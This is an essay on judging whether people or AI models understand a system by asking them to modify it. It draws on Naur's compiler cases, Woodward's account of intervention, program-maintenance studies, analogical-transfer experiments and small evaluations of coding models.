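# Testing understanding by modification rather than explanation in AI evaluations

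## What a test by modification is and what it can show

A modification test checks whether someone understands a system by having them change it. The examiner names a requirement that the system does not yet meet, and the subject, a person or an AI model, has to alter the system so that it meets the requirement and otherwise works as before. The system can be a program, an engine, a concept or a neural network. People more often check each other's understanding by asking for an explanation. Explanations are quick to collect, but a subject can sometimes give a good one from memory or from a general sense of how such explanations usually go. The computer scientist Peter Naur made the link between understanding and change central to his view of programming in the 1980s. The link has come up again with language models, AI systems that write text and code and that can define concepts they then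 fail to use.

### One program, three questions

Consider six lines in the programming language Python:

```
def unique(names):
    kept = []
    for name in names:
        if name not in kept:
            kept.append(name)
    return kept
```

In an explanation test, the examiner asks what the function does and why it works. A good answer is that it goes through a list of names and keeps a name only if it has not kept that name already, so it returns each name once, in order of first appearance. In a prediction test, the examiner asks what the function will return for a particular list, say Bo, Al, Bo, bo. The answer is Bo, Al, bo, because Python treats capital and small letters as different. In a modification test, the examiner asks for a change to the function so that it treats Bo and bo as the same name and returns whichever spelling came first.

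A correct edit adds a second list, of lowercase names, and uses it only for comparing. Two other tempting edits go wrong. If the subject converts every name to lowercase at the top of the loop, the function removes the repeats but also loses the capitals, returning bo, al. That is a side effect, a change in behaviour that nobody asked for. If the subject converts only the incoming name, and only for the comparison, "bo" never matches the "Bo" already on the list, so the function lets through exact repeats of Bo that it used to catch. To find the correct edit, the subject has to see that the original function both checks names against `kept` and returns it as the result. Someone can give the explanation above word for word without having noticed this.

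In *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?*, van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) put all three kinds of question to the free versions of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, using C++ code from three widely used libraries. They studied small patterns of code that reliably mislead human readers, such as writing the number eleven as 013, which C++ reads in base eight. The models' explanations were almost always correct, and accuracy fell only to 90 per cent for code with unusual number notation. The notation affected predictions more. ChatGPT predicted the right output for five out of five programs with ordinary notation, but for only two out of five with unusual notation.

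In the modification test, the models had to insert or remove a confusing pattern without changing what the code did. When asked to make one variable serve two purposes, ChatGPT returned the original code unchanged every time, and all of those answers passed the library's own tests. Van de Wetering and colleagues therefore gave separate scores for whether the code still worked and whether the model had made the change, and any modification test needs both scores.

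The samples were small, with five programs per pattern for prediction and twenty for the other tasks. An answer that was right only in general terms could also pass the explanation task more easily than the prediction task, so some of the gap may come from lenient marking. But an examiner who relies on explanations would face the same problem.

### Who makes the change, and whose understanding is at stake

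In an altered-item test, the examiner changes the item and the subject only has to keep answering correctly. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) describes a version in which the right answer stays the same: the examiner rewrites a program in different code with the same meaning and checks whether a model still predicts its output. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026), the right answer changes. For example, a program can meet a request for the distinct values in a list either by keeping them in order of first appearance or by sorting them. The examiner shows the model example outputs that follow one rule, then outputs that follow the other, and checks whether the model writes a program each time that matches the examples and also works on new inputs.

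Such tests are good at exposing a subject who has memorised the original item. But they do not require the subject to work out where an existing system needs changing, or to avoid breaking the rest of it.

It also matters who the subject is. When a coding model repairs a program, the model is the subject and the program is the system. But if a researcher edits a language model's internals to change its output, the researcher is the subject and the model is the system, so success supports the researcher's account of how the model works and is not evidence that the model understands anything. *Evaluating Understanding*, a workshop-length 2017 proposal by Bieger and Thórisson, makes the same distinction between an AI system's understanding of the world and people's understanding of the AI system.

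### What a pass is worth

A pass is evidence of understanding only so far as subjects who understand pass more often than subjects who do not. The examiner needs an estimate of both rates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives

odds of understanding after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with understanding ÷ pass rate without it).

Passing a modification test can be stronger evidence of understanding than passing an explanation test, even if subjects who understand the system pass the modification test less often. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the examiner begins at even odds. Subjects who understand the system pass the explanation test 95 per cent of the time, and those who do not understand it pass 80 per cent of the time, because plausible explanations are easy to produce. A pass therefore raises the examiner's belief that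 the subject understands from 0.50 to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80), or about 0.54. The modification test is harder, with pass rates of 80 per cent for subjects who understand and 20 per cent for those who do not, so a pass raises the examiner's belief from 0.50 to 0.80.

With the same numbers, failing either test lowers the examiner's belief that the subject understands to 0.20, so a bad explanation is as informative as a bad edit. But bad explanations are rarer, because only one subject in eight fails the explanation test, compared with one in two for the modification test.

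None of this makes modification inherently a better test. If the subject may have seen the answer beforehand, so that the pass rate without understanding rises from 0.20 to 0.60, a pass raises the probability that the subject understands to only 0.57.

The calculation requires a definite meaning for "without understanding". *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) provides one definition, based on performance over a whole domain of questions. The subject's average score has to be fairly high (they suggest 0.7 out of 1) and ridiculous answers have to be very rare (below one in a thousand, for example). A subject then passes without understanding if it does well on the items the examiner picked and badly on the rest.

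Leyton-Brown and Shoham give explanations a much larger role than they have in the invented numbers. An examiner using random questions alone would need about 3,000 of them, with no ridiculous answer among them, to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of ridiculous answers is under one in a thousand. Asking for explanations reduces the number of questions needed, they argue, because a subject who can explain an answer can also answer many similar questions. Where that is true, a subject without understanding will almost never pass an explanation test, so passing is very good evidence of understanding. It seems to have been less true of the models that van de Wetering and colleagues tested, which described code correctly more often than they predicted its output correctly. The disagreement is therefore largely about an empirical question, which is how reliably a given subject who can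 explain an answer can also answer similar questions.

Several things can raise the pass rate without understanding, most obviously memory. Van de Wetering and colleagues found that the models removed confusing patterns more reliably than they inserted them, and suggest that removal may only require recognising a familiar pattern and substituting its usual replacement. Using an unfamiliar system makes it harder to pass from memory.

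A subject who can see the examiner's tests and run them at will can also pass by trial and error. If the test for the name-listing function only counted the names returned, the edit that destroys the capitals would pass. Hiding the tests and limiting the number of attempts help prevent this. A subject may also get the change from a colleague or an AI tool, in which case the pass is evidence more about the helper than about the subject.

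Some changes work wherever the subject makes them. Suppose the subject claims that repeated names enter a long program at one particular step, and adds a filter there that removes them. The output is now clean, but the same filter would have cleaned it at any later step, so the success does not support the claim about where the repeats came from. The examiner has to try the same change in other places and compare the results.

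### The philosophical basis

The philosopher James Woodward's view that explanation and control are closely connected gives a reason to expect people who understand a system to be better at changing it. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), he holds that a relationship is explanatory if someone could in principle use it for manipulation, because they could use it to predict how one thing would change if they changed another.

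The relevant kind of change is an intervention, roughly an ideal experiment in which a change to one factor can affect the outcome only through that factor. Woodward's example is a barometer, whose reading falls before storms and so predicts them well. But if someone picks readings at random and nails the dial in place at each one, storms occur exactly as they would have otherwise, so the reading does not explain the storm. A subject who knew only the correlation would do well on a test of predicting storms but fail a task that required altering something.

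An explanation in Woodward's sense lets a person answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of the electric field around a long charged wire. A physicist who can explain the field's strength from Coulomb's law, which relates electric force to charge and distance, can also work out the field if the wire is bent into a loop. The explanation leaves out the wire's colour because changing it would not affect the field. Explanations differ in the range of changes they cover. The rule that a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch holds only until the spring is stretched too far, and a subject who has learned the rule may not know where it stops holding. A single successful modification tests only one of the changes an explanation covers.

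These points concern what a good explanation contains, but a subject can recite one without understanding it. Alison Hills's account of understanding why something is so, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), adds a requirement on the person. Someone might accept on another's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim idea of how the reason supports the conclusion. For Hills, understanding requires "cognitive control" of the relationship between the reason and the conclusion, including the ability to draw a variety of further inferences from it.

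Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that such abilities are not special, because even knowing that a traffic light is red involves an ability to track its colour as it changes. This matters little for testing, since Khalifa accepts that understanding involves abilities and denies only that they are unusual. A bigger problem for modification tests is that the manipulation Hills has in mind is mental, so an oral examination full of new cases could probe the same ability without anyone manipulating the system itself.

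### The mechanic and the astronomer

A mechanic can pass a test that requires a running engine by replacing one part after another, without knowing how engines work. Suppose any one of ten parts could be at fault. With unlimited attempts, this mechanic and an expert both always succeed, so an examiner who began at even odds on whether the person being tested is an expert stays there. If the examiner allows only one replacement, the mechanic who guesses succeeds one time in ten. If an expert succeeds eight times in ten (again an invented figure), a pass raises the probability that the person is an expert from 0.50 to 0.89.

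In *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, de Jong and De Haro (2025) say that for a device to be intelligible to someone, that person must be able to recognise the characteristic consequences of its operation without actually operating it. This mechanic can't do that, and has to start the engine after each swap to find out what happens. The mechanic has still learned something. If the new part differs from the old one only in being sound, the last swap was a fair intervention and showed which part was at fault, though the mechanic still doesn't know how that part caused the problem.

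De Jong and De Haro also show why someone can fail a modification test and still understand the device in another way. A taxi driver may understand a car well enough to drive it for a living but be unable to fix it when it breaks down. They say that operating a device, designing one and finding new uses for one require different kinds of understanding, which an examiner can assess with different what-if questions. A modification test mostly assesses the kind needed for design. Their account covers physical devices, and they leave extending it to software for later work.

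The astronomer is the opposite case, someone who understands a star but cannot alter it. Woodward's phrase "in principle" covers this case. The relationship has to describe correctly what a change would do, whether or not anyone can make the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the moon and the tides, where there may be no physically possible way to alter the moon's pull without also disturbing the tides by some other route. Newton's theory can still be used to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull were different, and Woodward takes that to be enough. *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) takes a similar position on what the person who understands must be able to do, requiring only mental manipulation.

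An examiner can therefore ask the astronomer what would happen if the star had twice its mass, or have the astronomer change a computer model of the star and predict the result before running it. However, the model may leave out processes that matter in the real star, and the astronomer's success with the model would not reveal them.

It makes sense to use a modification test alongside other tests, because people can pass it without understanding, and some people who do understand can't take it. Bieger and Thórisson proposed four tests of understanding: predicting a phenomenon, achieving goals with it, explaining it, and creating or re-creating it. A sufficiently complete model counts as re-creation, so the last test can be applied even to the solar system.

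The running example is an electronic circuit that adds binary digits. In a goal-achievement test, the subject might have to switch one output on before a deadline while keeping another off throughout. This resembles a modification test because it forbids side effects, but the subject sets the inputs and doesn't change the wiring. In a re-creation test, the subject might have to build an OR gate, which gives a 1 if either input is 1, from one AND gate and three NOT gates.

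Bieger and Thórisson think that a subject without understanding could pass some of the four tests but is unlikely to pass them all. With the invented rates used earlier, passing both the explanation test and the modification test would raise belief that a subject understands from 0.50 to about 0.83, provided that, among subjects without understanding, passing one test doesn't make passing the other more likely. That condition often fails. For example, a subject who has memorised a textbook chapter on adding circuits can take the explanation, the predictions and the wiring diagram from the same pages.

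## Programmers asked to change a program they did not write

The main example in Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A team that Naur calls group A had built one for a programming language L, and it worked very well. Group B then had to build a compiler for a slightly extended version of L on a different computer. Group B decided to start from group A's compiler and contracted with group A for support. Group A provided the annotated program text, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

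During the design phase, group B worked out ways to add the extensions and sent them to group A for review. In several major cases, group A found that the proposal did not use facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Instead, group B had proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A saw this instantly and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure. With this advice, group B got the compiler it wanted.

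Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the new compiler, without guidance from group A. About ten years after that, a member of group A found that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that miscellaneous additions had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur's second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The producer's fault-finding programmers had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had the documentation and full guidance on using it, but regularly got into difficulties that the fault-finding programmers could clear up easily.

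Group B's proposals were in effect a modification test, which the group partly failed despite having the explanation. The case shows that motivated professionals can have a full written explanation and still miss what it implies for a change. It doesn't show that the same people could explain the compiler but not extend it, because Naur doesn't record whether group B could have explained the design. The judges had designed the compiler and may have preferred their own way of doing things. The compiler's later decay suggests that more than taste was involved, although ten years of changes by many people can spoil a program for other reasons. Both cases are anecdotes that Naur knew at first hand or heard from people who did.

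### Naur's "theory" of a program

Naur concluded that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a person who has a theory knows how to do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Someone can fish or tell jokes intelligently, and correct their own mistakes, without having a theory of either.

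A theory in this sense includes knowing where it applies. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, a person must know that force equals mass times acceleration, see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other cases like them. Naur thought nobody could reduce this sense of similarity to rules, any more than they could write rules for recognising a face or a tune.

He gave three marks of a programmer who has the theory of a program. The programmer can explain how each part of the program relates to the part of the world it deals with, and why each part is the way it is. When someone wants the program to do something new, the programmer can also respond constructively, by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does. Group B fell short on the third mark when it failed to see that the compiler's existing facilities could handle the extensions.

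Two of Naur's three marks of having a program's theory are abilities to explain, so his account does not support dropping explanation tests altogether. He objects to treating a document as a substitute for the person. Someone with the theory can answer questions that the documentation's writers never thought of, and an examiner can ask such questions as well as request a change.

Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it, and that the death becomes visible when nobody can respond intelligently to a demand for modification. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and advised a new team to discard the old text and solve the problem afresh. He also made the weaker, more believable claim that an attempt at revival might lead to a different theory from the original. A developer who takes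 over code that an AI wrote faces a similar problem, perhaps with no original team to ask.

His remarks about correctness matter more for testing. Programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour. Some of these fit the theory of the program or extend it naturally, while others are patches with no connection to it. The earlier function that lists names without repeats is a small example. To make it ignore capitals, the correct edit kept a second list of lowercase names for comparison. A subject could instead leave the original loop alone and add another at the end that goes through the finished list and drops any name that differs from an earlier one only in its capitals. Both versions return the same result for every list of names, but the second decides what counts as a repeat in two places, so anyone who later changes that rule has to find both.

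An examiner cannot tell these edits apart by testing the output. Naur held that only a programmer with the theory of the program can see the difference. If so, the examiner needs the theory too. A modification test may therefore need a third score for whether the change fits the design, in addition to checks that the program still works and that the subject has really made the change. Poor fit with the design is one reason maintainers of real software sometimes reject patches that work.

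### Reading the whole program or only part of it

Naur had no experiments on how much of a program people need to understand before they can change it. Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues studied this in *Mental models and software maintenance* (1987) by videotaping experienced programmers as they added to a personnel database. (Later researchers usually cite the study under another author's name, David Littman.) Some programmers used what the researchers called a systematic strategy, tracing the flow of data through the program to understand how it behaved as a whole. Others used an as-needed strategy, looking for the part they had to change and studying as little else as possible. The systematic readers modified the program more successfully. According to the researchers, this was because systematic study made it easier to detect interactions between parts of the program.

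Letovsky and Soloway (1986), in *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, give a detailed example of how a programmer can miss such an interaction. They asked six professional programmers to change a personnel database program of about 300 lines so that a user could restore a record they had deleted earlier in the same session. Three finished in the 90 minutes allowed.

One programmer used the existing routine for deleting records as a template and found a line in it that added one to a counter. According to the documentation, the counter held the number of changes to the database in the current session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," the programmer said, and copied the line into the new routine.

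The documentation was accurate, but it didn't give the reason for counting. At the end of a session, a distant part of the program checked the counter to decide whether to save the database. Restoring a record undoes a deletion, so the new routine should have subtracted one. With the copied line, if a user deleted a record and then restored it, the program would save an unchanged database. This would waste time but lose nothing, and the edit would pass a test that only checked for the restored record. The programmer could also have passed an explanation test about what the counter held, but didn't know what the counter was for, which belongs to Naur's second mark.

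Another line in the same routine set the pointer to the current record to zero, to stop the program's search routine from reusing the pointer in the next command. One programmer was very confused by the line and followed the data through the program until the line's purpose became clear. A more experienced programmer immediately gave a plausible but wrong explanation, that zero made sense because the record was being deleted and the documentation said zero meant no such record existed. As a result, that programmer's version searched the database unnecessarily whenever a user restored a record just after deleting it.

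These failures suggest that partial reading is risky, but the programmers in Koenemann and Robertson's 1991 study, *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, relied on it with much better results. The researchers gave 12 programmers with 4 to 15 years' experience a 636-line Pascal program that formatted text for printing. It had a short main section and 39 procedures and functions, which are named blocks of code that other parts of a program can call. Each programmer was assigned one of four changes: adding boldface, centring headers and footers, changing how underlining worked, or changing the default footer. The programmers asked for pieces of code or documentation one at a time and said what they were thinking as they worked.

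On average, the programmers looked at only a fifth of the procedures and functions, which contained less than a third of the program's lines. Nobody read more than about half of the code, and one person read only a tenth. They never came across a reference to about a quarter of the procedures and functions. None of them read the code systematically, and Koenemann and Robertson found only two occasions when someone traced in detail how a piece of code ran in order to understand it.

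The programmers working on headers and footers managed with so little by guessing from names, such as `putfoot`, where the program printed the footer. One guessed that there must also be a procedure called `puthead`, without knowing which part of the program called it, and added, "And I don't really care?" Both procedures relied on a third, `puttl`, which printed the title line. A programmer could add the centring code once in `puttl`, or put identical code into both `puthead` and `putfoot`. Either would work, but duplicating the code would make a later change harder.

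Koenemann and Robertson say that the programmers generally performed well but missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. They don't give a count of correct changes, which makes it hard to compare this performance with the 1987 result. The programmers couldn't run their edited programs, and Koenemann and Robertson thought that running them would have made most of the missed interactions obvious immediately. In ordinary work, then, the as-needed readers would probably have fixed more of their mistakes, but an examiner would have found it harder to tell whether they had understood an interaction beforehand or discovered it from a failed run.

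### How much understanding a successful change requires

Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference between the two experiments to program size. Reading everything is practical in a program of about 200 lines, the length later researchers give for the 1987 database, but takes too much effort as programs grow. This helps explain why nobody read the whole formatter, but not why the people who read a small part of it did well. The type of change probably matters more here. A routine for restoring records has to work with the code for saving and searching, which is elsewhere in the program, whereas centring a header mostly involves the code that prints it.

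A successful change is therefore evidence that the subject understands the code it touches and any distant code its success depends on. Someone who centred the headers had to find out where the formatter printed them, but didn't need to know how it underlined text. None of the programmers working on headers and footers looked at the underlining procedure. They had all read a summary of the program before they started, so they could probably have described the whole program reasonably well. An explanation test on the program in general and a modification test on its headers would have tested different knowledge, and neither would have shown that they understood most of the code.

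Programmers also adjust how much they learn to the change they have to make. In *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, Singer and Lethbridge followed one software engineer for two years after he joined a large telecommunications company. When he fixed faults, he learned only as much as he needed for that problem, and tended to forget it when he moved on. When he added a new feature, he spent much more time learning how the whole system worked, because the feature had to work with all the others. This is only one person, and much of the evidence is his own account at regular meetings. But if the pattern is common, an examiner who asks for a small repair will often be testing someone who has learned just enough to make it, even if that person could have learned much more.

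Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, later found some benefit from getting an overview first, in a program much longer than either of the earlier ones. They asked 38 computer science students to remove all uses of ISBNs from a 3,600-line library system and then add borrowers' e-mail addresses. They counted students as systematic if they tried to get an overview of the program before changing it, which is much less demanding than tracing everything. Of the 22 systematic students, 73 per cent got both changes right, compared with 50 per cent of the other 16. The systematic students took longer over the first change (a median of 53 minutes against 39) but less time over the second (59 against 70).

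The students chose their own strategies, so the more careful or able students may have been more likely to look around first. With such small groups, a difference of this size could also easily be due to chance. Still, half of the students who started without an overview succeeded at both changes. One student in that group described deleting the field that held the ISBN, using the resulting error messages to find some of the other places that needed changing, and then searching the program's dialogue windows for the rest. The programming tool therefore traced some of the connections for the student. An examiner who wants to know whether the subject can trace them would do better to ask for a list of the affected places before allowing the first edit.

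Shaft and Vessey (2006), in *The Role of Cognitive Fit*, compared comprehension and modification more directly by measuring both in the same people. They had 24 professionals each modify two business-style programs of just over 400 lines. One handled payroll, a subject the professionals knew well, and the other analysed water quality, an unfamiliar one. Some had to change what the programs did, and others had to change the order in which the programs did it. Everyone answered questions about each program before and after modifying it, so Shaft and Vessey could measure how much comprehension improved during the work.

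Shaft and Vessey expected programmers to think mainly about a program's purpose when they knew its subject, and to rely more on the details of the code when they didn't. Programmers whose understanding improved more made better modifications only when the change called for the kind of knowledge they were likely to focus on. When it called for the other kind, those who improved more made worse modifications. Shaft and Vessey's explanation is that learning about the program took attention away from changing it. They looked at improvement during the task, so the result doesn't mean that people who understand a program less are better at changing it. But an examiner can't assume that a higher score on general questions about a program will go with a better modification. The questions have to concern the kind of knowledge that the change requires.

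### Choosing a change that reaches further

An examiner can test understanding of several parts of a program by asking for a change that depends on all of them. In 2004, Robillard, Coelho and Murphy gave five developers such a task in *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code*. The program was jEdit, a text editor of about 65,000 lines, too long to read in the three hours available. It automatically saved backup copies of files, and the developers had to add a way for users to turn this off. The researchers' own solution took about 65 lines of code in six files. One part was a single line, but writing it required detailed knowledge of how the editor kept track of unsaved changes, so the length of a change is a poor guide to how much understanding it needs. The written requirements didn't mention this part, although the tests given to the developers checked for it.

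The researchers graded a correct solution as a success if it respected jEdit's design and as "inelegant" if it didn't. One of the researchers, who knew the relevant code in detail, did the grading and marked a solution down only if it clearly broke an existing structure, for example by typing in a fixed value that the program should have looked up in its settings. Naur thought that nobody could state the criteria for this kind of judgement. The grader's rule covers only obvious cases, but it suggests that an examiner can mark design without relying entirely on intuition.

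Two developers produced very good solutions in just over half of the two hours allowed for coding. Two others had no working solution at the end, and the fifth had a working but low-quality one. These three had each put nearly all of the new code in one place, although jEdit's design called for spreading it out. The two successful developers searched for the code that the change would affect, following references from one part of the program to another, and wrote a detailed plan before editing anything. They too did this without reading the program line by line. One of the unsuccessful developers scrolled past the most important piece of code, even though the word "Autosave" was visible in it.

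The study had only five participants and one task, and the two who failed were also the least experienced, so it can't establish that planning caused the better results. But the successful developers didn't quite follow either of the 1987 strategies. They read selectively, like the as-needed programmers, while looking for the distant connections that the systematic programmers had found by tracing the whole program. A well-chosen change can test for this ability in a program that nobody has time to read in full.

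Examiners can go further and ask for a change to the program's design. In *Program Comprehension as Fact Finding*, LaToza, Garlan and colleagues asked 13 developers to improve the design of a 54,000-line program. A subject can't do this well by finding one convenient place for a patch. However, the examiner then has to judge whether the new design is better, and can't determine that by running the program.

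## Students asked to use what they learned on a changed problem

Transfer means applying something learned in one situation to a problem in another. The best-known experiments on it use a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Strong rays would destroy the tumour but also the healthy tissue on the way to it, while weak rays would harm neither. People have to work out how the doctor can use the rays to destroy the tumour and spare the tissue. Like a modification test, the puzzle has a requirement and a forbidden side effect, but people only propose a procedure and nobody tries it out.

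A good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at the same time, so that they add up to a strong dose only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 subjects thought of this, both with prompting. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) tried to help people find this solution with a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Roads lead out from the fortress in all directions, and they are mined so that small groups can cross safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups and sends each down a different road, so that they all reach the fortress at once.

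In one experiment, 50 students tried to solve the tumour problem without reading a story, and 8 per cent came up with the converging rays. Another 47 first read the fortress story, with a note that it might help, and 76 per cent came up with at least the main idea. A further 45 had the same note but read about a general who sends small groups down all the roads to put on a parade for the whole country, and only 49 per cent got the idea. The two stories gave nearly identical descriptions of the solution but different reasons for using it, so how well the general's problem matched the doctor's also mattered.

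A resemblance can also mislead people. In a smaller experiment, ten students read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them suggested cutting or tunnelling through to the tumour, even though the problem rules out an operation, compared with 13 of the 30 students in the other groups. Gick and Holyoak counted every suggestion, including any that students later rejected. An examiner can still use this effect by changing a problem so that the solution from the lesson breaks one of the requirements.

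### What a hint reveals

These readers all knew the story might help. In a later experiment, 27 people memorised three stories, including the one about the fortress, as a memory task. After a break of a few minutes, they worked on the tumour problem. Twelve of them read that one of the stories might give them a hint, but not which one, and 11 (92 per cent) found the converging rays. Of the 15 who got no hint, only 3 (20 per cent) did. Two of those three gave incomplete answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 made the connection unprompted. Bauernschmidt later replicated the benefit of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

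The two groups remembered the fortress story about equally well. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 statements, of which the hint group recalled 32 on average and the other group 34. All 27 people wrote down that the roads led out like spokes. They had restated the knowledge they needed a few minutes earlier, but most of them didn't use it until someone suggested that they should.

This makes failure without a hint very weak evidence that someone lacks the knowledge. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a person has read the fortress story, and assumes that 8 per cent of people who haven't read it would solve the problem. If the person fails without a hint, the probability that they have read the story drops only to 47 per cent. If they fail with a hint, it drops to 8 per cent, assuming the hint doesn't help people who haven't read the story. These figures are rough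 because the groups were small and came from different experiments, but the difference is large.

An examiner can get both pieces of information by asking for the change first and giving a hint only to those who fail. Gick and Holyoak did this with 17 people who had memorised only the fortress story. Forty-one per cent found the converging-rays solution without help, another 35 per cent found it after the hint, and 24 per cent never did. Naur's group B, which overlooked the compiler's existing facilities until group A pointed them out, may have been like the people who needed the hint.

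Someone could object that a hint gives away part of what the examiner wants to test. For Naur, having a theory includes recognising new cases it applies to, and experts seem to be better at this. The Carnegie Foundation essay *The Assessment of "Understanding"* (2008) describes a study in which physics students and professors sorted textbook problems into groups. The students tended to group problems by visible features, such as pulleys, and the professors by the physical laws involved. On this view, someone who needs the hint knows the material but understands it less well than someone who doesn't need it.

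In experiments published in 1983, the same researchers found that giving readers the principle in words or as a diagram, or asking them to summarise the story, did not help them much in making the connection. People did better after reading two different stories with the same kind of solution, although another team did not always find this. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people who wrote better accounts of what two stories had in common were more likely to solve the new problem. An explanation that people work out for themselves can therefore be a good sign that they will use it, even though being given one helps them little.

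### How far a problem is from the lesson

Psychologists call transfer near or far depending on how much the new situation differs from the old one, and they have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens at all. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (Barnett and Ceci, 2002) attributes the lack of progress to comparisons between unlike studies, because a situation can differ from the lesson in nine ways. Three concern what the person has to transfer, and six concern the circumstances.

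Suppose a Python class has used the earlier name-listing function to teach the general point that a program can compare simplified versions of names and still return the originals. A near modification task, in an exam the next morning, might ask students to change a similar function for city names so that it ignores capitalization. A far one might come up a year later, when a former student works in a library with a paper card catalogue. Staff keep filing the same book twice, under "The Odyssey" and "Odyssey, The", and the former student has to change the filing instructions to prevent this while keeping each title on the card as the publisher printed it.

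| Dimension | Near task | Far task |
|---|---|---|
| What the person learned | A specific edit | A general principle |
| What counts as better performance | Making the edit correctly | Thinking of this approach at all |
| Demands on memory | Carrying out a method the exam question names | Remembering the principle and noticing that it applies |
| Subject | Python | Cataloguing |
| Place | The same classroom | A library |
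| Time since the lesson | One day | One year |
| Purpose | An exam | A job |
| Other people | Working alone | Working with colleagues |
| Medium | Typed code | Paper cards |

The tumour problem is far from the fortress story in subject but near it in most other respects, since people read both on paper, minutes apart in the same session. The hint changed only the demands on memory, because people no longer had to notice for themselves that a story was relevant. That change raised the success rate from 20 to 92 per cent.

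A near task is easier to pass by copying. A student who has memorised the edit for capitals could repeat it for cities without seeing why the function needs two lists. The librarian can't copy the code, so success would be much better evidence that they understood the principle. But a librarian who fails may have forgotten the class, or may never have connected it with filing cards.

*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* describes how divided researchers were about transfer by the mid-2000s. Some found it very hard to demonstrate, some saw it everywhere, and others doubted that the concept was workable. In a talk, the psychologist Daniel Schwartz quotes one sceptic, Douglas Detterman, who wrote that most studies fail to find transfer and that the rest find it only by very generous criteria. Researchers agree more about transfer between similar problems. Catrambone and Holyoak note that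 beginners in statistics and programming often use one worked example as a guide to another, but that people do this much less often when the problems come from different fields and look different. Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to look for a single figure for how much far transfer people achieve. If they are right, an examiner who reports that a subject failed to transfer something also has to say how the new task differed from the old one.

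### Letting people learn during the test

Detterman's sceptical reading depends on what researchers count as transfer. Bransford and Schwartz, in *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), object that most studies use "sequestered problem solving", in which the subject gets one attempt at a new problem, without books, colleagues, feedback or a chance to revise. People rarely work like this outside an exam, and Bransford and Schwartz argue that such tests miss much of the benefit of earlier learning, which is that it makes later learning easier. They propose measuring this "preparation for future learning" directly.

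In one of their examples, fifth-graders and college students each had to write a plan for saving bald eagles from extinction. Neither group's plans were anywhere near adequate, so the plans alone would have shown little benefit from the college students' extra years of education. A difference appeared when the researchers asked what the students would want to find out before making a plan. The fifth-graders mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they ate. The college students were more likely to ask about the eagles' habitat and what else lived there, which showed that they had a better idea of what they needed to learn.

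Schwartz and Taylor Martin later tested the idea with school students learning statistics. Some students tried to invent their own way of comparing scores, while others learned a standard method and practised it. *Learning By Doing* (2016), a blog about cognitive science, explains the two kinds of test Schwartz and Martin compared. In one, students face a new problem without help, and in the other they first get something to learn from, such as a worked example. The two groups did about equally well on a new problem with no worked example. When the test included a worked example, the students who had tried to invent a method learned more from it.

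Limiting a subject's attempts in a modification test, as advised earlier, stops the subject from guessing but also hides how quickly they can learn from a failed attempt. An examiner can limit guessing and still measure learning by giving everyone the same new material, letting them study it, and then setting a change that depends on it, with few attempts allowed. A 2026 trial of AI help for developers also measured learning, by testing what they knew about an unfamiliar software library after they had worked with it.

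### Explaining code and writing it

Studies of beginning programmers compare how well the same people explain code with how well they work with it. *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) analysed the exams of 38 students who had just finished a first course in Java. Some questions asked students to explain in plain English what a piece of code did. If the code added up a list of numbers, students got a low mark for correctly describing each line and a high mark for saying that it finds the total. Other questions asked students to trace code, which means working out its result by hand, or to write their own.

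Students who explained code better also tended to write it better, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between tracing and writing was also 0.56. Explaining and tracing code with loops together accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in writing marks.

The type of explanation made a big difference. The same students averaged 75 per cent for matching programming terms to their definitions, but 40 per cent for explaining code and 37 per cent for writing it. Testing only definitions would have made the class look much stronger, and language models can show a similar gap between defining a concept and using it. Explaining the purpose of unfamiliar code is a harder explanation test, and students can't pass it by memorising the textbook.

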